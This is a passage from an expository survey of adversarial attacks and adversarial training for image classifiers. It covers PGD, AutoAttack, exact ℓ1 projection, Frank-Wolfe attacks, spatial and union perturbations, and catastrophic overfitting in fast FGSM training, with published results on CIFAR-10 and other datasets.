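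PGD also loses its advantage over FGSM when the attacker doesn't have the network's weights. Mądry and colleagues made adversarial images using an ordinarily trained copy of their CIFAR-10 network, then tested the defended network on them. Its accuracy was 85.6% on FGSM images and 86.0% on images from seven-step PGD. The extra steps probably fit the perturbation more closely to the copy, which doesn't help against a different network.

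### How high the peaks are

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the result depends on where gradient ascent starts. They took five test images, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran each attack until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and defended networks, although the final losses were much lower for the defended ones.

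The runs found different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the cube. On the line between two peaks, the loss dipped but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The set seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height, so it matters little which one an attack reaches.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every such attack. They acknowledged that an isolated maximum with much higher loss could still exist undetected, since random restarts would be unlikely to land near it.

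### What a failed attack leaves open

Once an attacker has found an adversarial example, anyone can check it by confirming that every pixel is within its limits, running the network and comparing the output with the correct label. If the output is wrong, the network has failed on that image, however crude the search was.

A failed search can't prove that S(x) contains no adversarial example, because it tries only some of the points in the set. On MNIST, the model correctly classified 93.2% of the images under the 40-step attack, but only 89.3% under an attack with more steps and restarts.

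More steps don't help if every run fails for the same reason. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a simple way this can happen. Suppose a network gives three classes the raw scores 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability is 0.87, and the cross-entropy loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's decision on any input, so the network is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the probability of the correct class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and computes a gradient of zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and stays where it is.

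A CIFAR-10 defence published in 2019 had a similar problem. Almost all entries of its gradient were zero, and PGD was ineffective until Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant. Without this correction, their improved version of PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 79.67%, compared with 81.30% on unaltered images. Other attacks reduced it to about 40%.

Researchers call gradients that mislead an attack in this way obfuscated gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences from a leading machine learning conference relied on them. Newer designs can have the same problem, including the defence Wang proposes in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). One of its steps picks the most probable class, which makes the network's output jump and blocks useful gradients. Because ordinary gradient attacks would overstate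 the defence's robustness, Wang also attacks it through substitute networks whose gradients are usable.

### Why FGSM accuracy is no longer accepted

FGSM tests only one point per image, so a network can pass by classifying that point correctly while misclassifying others in the perturbation set. Networks trained on FGSM examples at a large radius can do this, and Mądry and colleagues found that such networks had no robustness to PGD.

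They also give an example of an FGSM result that can't be a true measure of robustness. Uri Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. At that radius an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, since no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. A classifier must then give them all the same label, which is right about 10% of the time with ten equally common classes. FGSM had failed to find this simple attack.

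Low accuracy under FGSM is still good evidence that a network is vulnerable, and some papers report it alongside stronger tests. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports results for FGSM and PGD with 20 and 100 steps, but describes AutoAttack as the most reliable benchmark.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because PGD results depended too much on choices made by the people running the test, who were often the inventors of the defence. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

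- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which adjusts its own step size.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, run once for each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the output, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

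Auto-PGD explores the set with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones. Its first steps have size 2ε, the full width of the cube. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and more often after that. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving it, the attack continues from the best point found so far.

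The second loss avoids the scaling problem. For a correctly classified image, its basic form is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest, with a minus sign in front. For the scores 5, 3 and 1, this gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 doesn't change the result. The version in AutoAttack modifies this ratio to target a chosen wrong class.

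The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 54.84% under the best standard PGD setting and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. With the basic form of the new loss, the averages were 50.47% and 48.53%, respectively.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left one CIFAR-10 defence with 89.48% accuracy, while the second loss reduced it to zero. On another, FAB failed on every correctly classified image, but Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. Any one of these attacks can fail badly, so AutoAttack needs several that work in different ways.

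For Mądry and colleagues' own models, the changes were small. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.04% on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.8% in their table, and to 88.50% on MNIST, compared with 89.3%. These results broadly support their conjecture about gradient attacks. But gradients don't always lead to the worst input, even where they work well. On MNIST, the most effective single attack was Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. It reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD reduced it only to 90.57%.

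Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it finds every failure. For example, the network that FAB could not fool had 18.50% accuracy under the full AutoAttack, but RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, now lists 7.40% after a longer attack with 30 restarts of Square Attack.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced, and lists the AutoAttack result next to it. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues' model ranked 79th, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. An ordinarily trained network at the bottom of the list scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

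The top model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it on PGD examples made from 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original CIFAR-10 training set. They note that 40-step PGD, with a loss based on score differences, usually gives an accuracy only about one percentage point above AutoAttack's. A well-chosen PGD attack therefore approximates AutoAttack well for adversarially trained networks with usable gradients.

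Two other models have higher published figures. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modified the top model to suppress small variations in its internal features, and reported a record 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks the result second, at 73.10%, because an attack adapted to this change fooled the model on more images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer, rather than one of the convolutional networks that dominate the list. Their model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026, so the figure is their own measurement.

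The leaderboard has changed little recently. *VanillaBench* (2026), published in July, counts 98 robust models for this setting, none from after 2024. The scores apply only to this radius. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255 for a much smaller type of network trained with ten-step PGD.

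Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that larger models and more data will close the remaining gap. They fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimate that, even with unlimited training images, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This is a long extrapolation, since their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations.

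They also asked a small group of people to classify images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. From the answers, they estimated that human accuracy on AutoAttack images is also about 90%, because roughly one in ten no longer fits its original label. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem on MNIST at much larger radii. If the estimate is right, a network could score 100% at 8/255 only by giving the original label even when people no longer see that object in the image.

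## When the set is not a cube: sparse changes to images

PGD and AutoAttack, as described so far, search a cube. An ℓ1 ball instead limits the total change to the image, which allows sparse perturbations that alter a few pixels strongly and leave the rest unchanged.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, point out that an ℓ1 attack on images has to respect two constraints at once:

S(x) = {z : ‖z − x‖₁ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for every i}

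For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input numbers, they mostly use ε = 12. The brightness range matters much more for the ℓ1 ball than for a cube of radius 8/255, where it affects only pixels that are already close to black or white. The extreme points of the ℓ1 ball put the entire budget on one coordinate, which would have to change by 12 in a range only 1 wide, so they all lie outside the brightness range.

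### Filling coordinates in order

A sign step that spreads a budget of 12 evenly over 3,072 coordinates changes each by about 0.004, or one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Its first-order gain is 12 times the average absolute gradient entry, and in a large image most entries may be far smaller than the largest ones. Spending the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest entry also fails, because clipping removes most of the change.

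For example, take an image with three pixels, x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), a loss gradient of (3, 2, −1) and a budget of 0.5. The first pixel has the largest gradient, but it can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches white.

| Step | Altered image | Budget used | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget on the first pixel, then clip | (1, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Equal change to every pixel, then clip | (1, 0.67, 0.03) | 0.43 | 0.8 |
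| Fill pixels in order of gradient size | (1, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The last method raises the first pixel as far as it will go, for a gain of 0.3, and uses the remaining 0.4 of the budget on the second pixel, for a gain of 0.8. This is the best first-order step. Each unit of change to pixel i gains |gᵢ|, so moving budget to a pixel with a larger gradient always increases the total gain, as long as that pixel has room left. The equal step does fairly well here only because there are three pixels with gradients of similar size.

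The box therefore makes the best step less sparse than in the ℓ1 ball alone, where it would change only one coordinate. If brightness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a coordinate has room for a change of 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should change about 24 coordinates. Croce and Hein calculate an exact average of 24.7.

### Projection onto the intersection

Earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD projected onto the ball and then clipped the result to the brightness range. These two steps give the exact projection for a cube, but they can give the wrong point for an ℓ1 ball.

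Suppose an attack on the same three-pixel image has reached u = (1.5, 1, 0.2), which differs from x by (0.6, 0.5, 0). Projecting onto the ball subtracts 0.3 from both changes and leaves (0.3, 0.2, 0). Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1. The result, (1, 0.7, 0.2), uses only 0.3 of the 0.5 budget, because the projection allotted 0.3 to a pixel that can change by only 0.1. The closest point to u in S(x) is (1, 0.9, 0.2), which uses the whole budget. It is 0.51 away from u, compared with 0.58 for the clipped point.

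To compute the exact projection, write aᵢ for the size of the change |uᵢ − xᵢ|, and rᵢ for the room that pixel i has in that direction. The projection changes pixel i by

wᵢ = max(0, min(aᵢ − λ, rᵢ))

in the same direction as before. If these changes fit the budget with λ = 0, that is the answer. Otherwise λ is the number that makes them add up to exactly ε. In the example, λ is 0.1, which gives changes of 0.1 and 0.4.

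The formula follows from minimising the squared distance to u. At the best point, all pixels that are not at one of their limits fall short of aᵢ by the same amount λ, since otherwise moving a little of the change from one to another would reduce the distance. The total change falls piecewise linearly as λ rises, with its slope changing only at aᵢ and aᵢ − rᵢ. The algorithm sorts these values and goes through them until the total reaches ε. For n coordinates, this takes time proportional to n log n, the same as projection onto the ball alone.

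Croce and Hein prove that clipping after the ball projection never gives a larger ℓ1 change than the exact projection, and under mild conditions gives a strictly smaller one. In a simulation with random images, when a step changed fewer than about 50 coordinates, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the ball, while the clipped point landed well inside it. An attack that uses clipping therefore has difficulty reaching part of the set it is supposed to search.

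### What the earlier attacks missed

One attack with this flaw is Sparse ℓ1 Descent (SLIDE), which Tramèr and Boneh (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They found that changing one coordinate per step was too slow, so SLIDE changes a fixed share of the coordinates, those with the largest gradients, by equal amounts. The default on CIFAR-10 is 1%, or about 31 coordinates. SLIDE skips a pixel that is already black or white if the gradient would push it further, but its projection does not account for the box.

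Croce and Hein's replacement, ℓ1-APGD, uses the exact projection and adapts the number of coordinates it changes per step. Changing only about 24 at a time would make progress slow, so it starts with a fifth of all coordinates. At regular checks, it resets the number to two thirds of the coordinates altered in the best perturbation so far. The full version spends the first 30% of its steps in a ball of three times the permitted radius and the next 30% in one of twice the radius, then projects the result onto the permitted set and spends the remaining steps there.

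They compared the attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 12, giving SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD 100 steps each. They trained the first model in the table themselves, using ℓ1-APGD. The others come from Maini, Augustin, Rice and Carmon and their respective colleagues. The last column shows an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack with a larger budget.

| Model | Trained against | No attack | SLIDE | ℓ1-APGD | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
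|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and Hein | ℓ1 | 87.1% | 66.6% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| Maini and colleagues | ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 82.1% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 46.5% |
| Augustin and colleagues | ℓ2 | 91.1% | 48.8% | 37.1% | 31.0% |
| Rice and colleagues | ℓ2 | 89.1% | 32.3% | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Carmon and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 90.3% | 19.7% | 13.1% | 8.3% |

With the same number of steps, SLIDE overestimated robust accuracy by 3.5 to 11.7 percentage points on these models. Restarts did not close the gap. After ten restarts, SLIDE still gave a robust accuracy of 41.5% for the model from Augustin and colleagues. Maini and colleagues had reported 53.0% for their own model, 6.5 points above the AutoAttack result.

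The projection accounts for only part of these differences. Giving SLIDE the exact projection improved it slightly, so much of ℓ1-APGD's advantage must come from its adaptive steps. Some published figures were also wrong for other reasons. Kim and colleagues reported 81.18% robust accuracy for a model, but when Croce and Hein retrained it, its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 15.1%. SLIDE with restarts also reduced the retrained model's accuracy to 19.9%, so the projection error can't explain a gap of that size.

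On one model, from Xiao and colleagues, which has obfuscated gradients, ℓ1-APGD did worse than SLIDE, leaving 41.4% accuracy compared with 33.3%. An ℓ1 version of Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.2%. The box mattered for that attack as well. Clipping its random changes worked poorly, so Croce and Hein enlarged them threefold and projected them exactly.

### The extreme-point rule

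Filling pixels in order is one case of the rule that a linear function on a compact (closed and bounded) convex set reaches its maximum at an extreme point. Every point in such a set is a weighted average of extreme points, so the function's value there is the same weighted average of its values at those extreme points. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so at least one of those extreme points does as well or better.

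For a cube, the rule leads to a corner, which gives FGSM. At an extreme point of the ℓ1 ball cut by the box, at most one pixel is strictly between its original value and the edge of the brightness range. Every other pixel is unchanged, fully black or fully white. In the example, the second pixel, at 0.9, is the one in between.

### Frank-Wolfe attacks

An attack can also do without projection altogether. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, adapted an optimisation method from 1956. At each step, the attack computes the gradient at the current point xᵗ, finds the linear maximiser vᵗ of the perturbation set, and moves part of the way towards it:

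xᵗ⁺¹ = (1 − γ)xᵗ + γvᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1

The new point lies on the segment between two points of a convex set, so it can't leave the set. In the three-pixel example, the first linear maximiser is (1, 0.9, 0.2), and a step with γ = 0.5 leads to (0.95, 0.7, 0.2). Suppose the gradient there is (1, −2, 3). The third pixel now has the largest gradient and enough room for the whole budget, so the next linear maximiser is (0.9, 0.5, 0.7). Moving halfway towards it gives (0.925, 0.6, 0.45), a total change of 0.375.

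With a cube and γ = 1, a single step is FGSM. With smaller γ, each step also pulls the image back towards the original, because vᵗ is always measured from x. Chen and colleagues replace the gradient with a running average of past gradients to steady the direction. They compute the linear maximiser for the norm ball alone, so they must still clip to the brightness range. If vᵗ came from the filling rule above, it would satisfy both constraints without clipping.

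The attack's progress is measured by the largest first-order gain still available from the current point, max (z − xᵗ)·∇ₓL over all z in S(x). When this gain is zero, no small move within the set raises the loss to first order. The smallest gain reached in T steps is provably at most a constant divided by √T, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which isn't true of ReLU networks in general. Even when the assumption holds, the attack may settle at a point far from the worst input.

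In their experiments, the attacker had to produce a chosen wrong class on 1,000 MNIST images with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and on 250 ImageNet images with a radius of 0.05:

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST steps | ImageNet success | ImageNet steps | ImageNet change (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| FGSM repeated with momentum | 100% | 4.0 | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
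| Frank-Wolfe | 100% | 3.3 | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

Three of the attacks always succeeded against these undefended networks, so the comparison can't show which of the three is strongest. Frank-Wolfe needed fewer steps than PGD, but only slightly fewer than the other method with momentum. Its clear advantage was that it changed the ImageNet images less. A smaller change helps an attacker avoid notice, but it doesn't affect robust accuracy, because any misclassified point in the set counts as a failure.

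Frank-Wolfe seems a natural choice for the ℓ1 ball because each linear maximiser changes one coordinate, so ten steps can change at most ten. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, found that ten steps altered 2.78 values per CIFAR-10 image on average. But accuracy fell only from 94.37% to 92.08%, because their largest radius was 64/255, about a fiftieth of the budget that Croce and Hein used. Frank-Wolfe did better than their PGD attack, which left accuracy at 94.19%, but a PGD attack with almost no effect is a weak baseline.

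Tramèr and Boneh used a stronger projection attack, SLIDE. They ran it and an earlier ℓ1 Frank-Wolfe attack for up to 1,000 steps on undefended networks, and SLIDE reached a much higher loss. They suspect that the Frank-Wolfe attack can get stuck at a poor local maximum because its shrinking step size gives so much weight to the first few steps. The evidence so far favours projection for ℓ1 attacks on images, provided that the projection is exact.

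### Rotations and shifts

Many sets of harmless changes to a picture are not convex. The midpoint between two rotated copies of a photograph is a double exposure, which is not a rotation of the original. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran et al., 2017) tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Such a change has only three parameters, one angle and two distances.

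The permitted angles and distances do form a convex set, a three-dimensional box, and the loss has a gradient with respect to each of them. Engstrom and colleagues could therefore run 200 steps of PGD on the parameters instead of the pixels. They compared this with the worst of ten random choices and with a grid search over 775 combinations. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks:

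| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Ten random guesses at the angle and shift worked better than 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift for a few images, they found many low peaks where gradient ascent can stop, and on MNIST also large flat regions, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found peaks of similar height in the cube. Gradient attacks can therefore be unreliable even when the set of parameters is convex. With only three parameters, a tester can use a grid search instead.

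Grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 images with a black margin wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, so cropping does not explain the errors. Networks adversarially trained on an ℓ∞ ball also did poorly under grid search, with only 1.20% accuracy on MNIST and 6.02% on CIFAR-10.

### Unions of balls

If an attacker can choose between two kinds of change, the perturbation set is the union of the sets for each kind. This union is usually not convex, even if both sets are. For example, a diamond of radius 1 and a square of radius 0.6, both centred at the origin, are each convex. The point (1, 0) is in the diamond and (0.6, 0.6) is in the square, but their midpoint, (0.8, 0.3), is in neither.

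Maximising a linear function over this union is still easy, because the attacker can find the maximiser over each ball and keep the better one. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who mixes the two, for example by adding 30% of one perturbation to 70% of another. This doesn't help against a linear classifier, because the change in score is a weighted average of the changes the two perturbations would cause separately. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, mixing reduced accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts reduced another network's accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%. The averaging argument doesn't cover this case, because rotating an image half as far doesn't change each pixel half as much.

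Defending against the union of two perturbation sets is harder than defending against either set alone. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255 and ℓ1 attacks of radius 2000/255, or about 7.8. The network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had a robust accuracy of 71.0% against ℓ∞ attacks but 16.4% against ℓ1 attacks. The network trained only on ℓ1 attacks reached 66.2% against ℓ1 attacks. Training on the stronger of the two attacks for each image gave 61.1% against the union.

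They also prove that the conflict is unavoidable in some tasks. In their example, one feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label, while many other features each lean very slightly towards it. An ℓ1 change of 2 can reverse the strong feature, and a tiny ℓ∞ change can reverse all the weak ones. An input of one class with its strong feature reversed then looks just like an input of the other class with its weak features reversed. Any classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, so it can't average more than 50%. Real images need not behave like this, but the example shows that more training alone can't always remove the conflict.

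On MNIST, networks trained against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together reached at most 52.4% accuracy against the union of the three, partly because of misleading gradients. Training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 led the network to ignore brightness values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black and fall in this range, so their gradients are almost zero, even though a larger change to one of them can have a strong effect. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks had 66.9% accuracy against SLIDE, which is a gradient-based ℓ1 attack, but 15.0% against a gradient-free ℓ1 attack.

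Maini and colleagues later trained networks by choosing among ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps at every iteration of the attack. According to *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), this gave the best results at the time on CIFAR-10 against the union of the three perturbation sets, but made training take about ten times as long.

### The dispute over norm balls

Gilmer and colleagues object to norm balls as a model of real attackers and propose describing attackers by what they must preserve. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable while evading software that recognises the broadcast. Viewers will accept a cropped picture or a large border, so the attacker has no reason to stay within a small norm ball. Someone who plays a hidden command to a voice assistant only needs a recording that doesn't arouse suspicion,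 and there may be no original for it to resemble.

The results for rotations support this objection because they show that a network can do well in an ℓ∞ ball and fail under changes that people barely care about. Engstrom and colleagues describe the norm ball as a convention and note that images close enough in norm look alike, but that images can also look alike when they are far apart in norm. Tramèr and colleagues showed with altered MNIST digits that closeness in norm ensures similarity only for small radii.

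The main defence of norm balls is that anyone can check exactly whether an image is inside one, by adding up the pixel changes and comparing the total with the budget. There is no such formula for what people see as unchanged. If a network misclassifies an image inside a sufficiently small ball, it has made a real mistake, whether or not an attacker would use that image. A fixed set also makes results comparable, which allowed Croce and Hein to show that earlier ℓ1 figures were too high.

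This defence is compatible with the narrower claim that Gilmer and colleagues make. They exempt research with aims other than security, and they accept a limit on the number of changed features in one study of spam detection because its authors gave a realistic reason for it. But a limit of 30 degrees of rotation and three pixels of translation is as precise and easy to check as a norm ball, and it is closer to what someone streaming a boxing match might do. Norm balls also make it easy to maximise linear functions and compute projections. This is convenient for developing attacks and training methods, but it is no evidence that a real attacker would stay inside a norm ball.

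## Training on single-step examples: sudden loss of robustness

The attacks described so far take the network as it is. Adversarial training uses them to change it. The training algorithm works through the images in batches, and for each batch it first attacks the images and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

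minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x′, y) over x′ ∈ S(x) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Each attack step needs one gradient with respect to the input, and the weight update needs one more. Seven-step PGD therefore takes eight gradient computations per batch, compared with two for FGSM and one for ordinary training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) lists a training time of 4,966 minutes, almost three and a half days, for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

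FGSM produces only one point in S(x), so training on it minimizes a lower bound on the inner maximum. The training loss can fall because the network becomes accurate throughout S(x), or because its loss surface bends so that the FGSM step ends at a point with low loss while other points in S(x) still have higher loss.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with a loss that gave equal weight to each original image and its FGSM version. The error rate on FGSM images with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They measured this with the same attack they had used in training, so the result doesn't show whether the network had become robust in general or only to FGSM.

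Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found signs of the second outcome when they extended adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). Some of their networks classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, although the step is supposed to raise the loss. They called this label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label, and a single step is simple enough for a network to learn to recognise. If FGSM always brightened the corner pixel in pictures of cats and darkened it in pictures of dogs, the network could tell altered cats from altered dogs by that pixel alone. Kurakin and colleagues recommended computing the step without the correct label, for example by using the class that the network predicts.

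*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) described a more general failure, called gradient masking. The trained networks had developed small curves in the loss surface around the training images, so the gradient at an image was a poor guide to inputs with high loss. Training had taught the networks to produce weak perturbations without teaching them to resist strong ones. Two tests revealed this. Perturbations made on an undefended network fooled the trained network more often than FGSM perturbations made with its own gradient, and adding a small random step before the gradient step made the attack stronger because the random step left the curved region. As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues trained partly on perturbations from other, fixed networks, which the network in training can't weaken by changing its own gradient.

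### A random start

Tramèr and colleagues had also tried the random step in training, but with a narrower range of starting points, and Wong and colleagues note that the resulting networks did not resist full-strength PGD. Their own recipe is a single step of PGD, with step size α, from a random point anywhere in the cube. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts:

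| Training method | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
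| Seven-step PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |

The last row comes from a different network and a weaker test, with 20 steps and no restarts. All the other rows use lower-precision arithmetic, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and other techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. PGD training took 69 minutes with these techniques, so they account for most of the time saved. Replacing PGD with FGSM made training another 5.6 times faster.

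Wong and colleagues conclude that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the PGD result from Mądry and colleagues, but PGD training with the same speed-ups as the FGSM training was 4.6 percentage points more robust.

The two rows with 0.00% show what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during training on single-step examples. They trained the early-stopped network with the same method as the one above it, and its 38.86% shows that plain FGSM training produces some robustness before the collapse.

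*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) argues that random starts help by making the perturbations shorter, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate, rather than by making the training examples more varied. FGSM without a random start moves every pixel by exactly ε. Suppose that the random start is uniform between −ε and ε and does not affect the sign of the gradient. With α = ε, about half of the pixels then end at the edge of their range, and the others are spread evenly between no change and ε. The root-mean-square change is 0.82ε. With α = 1.25ε, which corresponds to the row for 10/255, it is 0.89ε. With α = 2ε, the setting at which robustness fell to zero again, every pixel reaches the edge wherever it started, so the perturbation is as long as FGSM's.

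*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) supports this explanation, since it found no catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training with a step of only 4/255. But a random start does not solve the problem at larger radii. At ε = 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a robust accuracy of 22.24% for random-start FGSM training and 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

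### Aligned gradients and larger noise

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed to keep the loss surface nearly linear by adding a penalty to the training loss. Their method, GradAlign, rewards a high value of

cos(∇ₓL at x, ∇ₓL at x + η)

where η is a random perturbation, as You and Lee (2025) explain in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*. This cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it stays near 1 throughout the cube, the gradient at the starting point remains a good guide for the whole step. The drawback is speed, because training must differentiate an expression that already contains gradients.

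GradAlign can also fail at larger radii. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it three times on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, and the model lost its robustness every time. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.02% at the best point in training and 0.00% at the end.

N-FGSM, introduced in *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge et al., 2022), lengthens the perturbation instead of shortening it. It draws the random start from a range wider than ε and does not clip the result, so training images can lie outside S(x). With noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, for example, a pixel can move by up to 3ε, and the root-mean-square change is 1.53ε. Tests of the trained network still use only images in S(x).

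These perturbations are longer than FGSM's, yet You and Lee report that N-FGSM prevents catastrophic overfitting, so length alone can't explain the collapse. The larger noise may help by making the final perturbation less predictable from the image. N-FGSM does not work everywhere, however. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested it on PathMNIST, a set of medical images of tissue, and the trained model's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 1.90%.

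### The collapse, batch by batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the order of events in the collapse. Pan trained a ResNet-18, a small version of the ResNet image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. Accuracy under ten-step PGD (PGD-10) fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network continued to resist FGSM.

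Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, or about every quarter of an epoch. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21. The table compares the last healthy set of weights in one run with the next one saved:

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

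More frequent measurements show that the cosine between the two attack directions fell first, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. PGD-10 accuracy dropped only afterwards, within about 75 batches. Of the images that had withstood PGD-10, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. In these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next one.

By the end, the FGSM step had stopped working as an attack, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images. This fits the rise in its accuracy on them. Even three-step PGD gave a robust accuracy of 86% for a network that PGD-10 could easily fool, so anyone using it to monitor training would have thought robustness was improving.

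Pan also kept a running average of the weights, with the update

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

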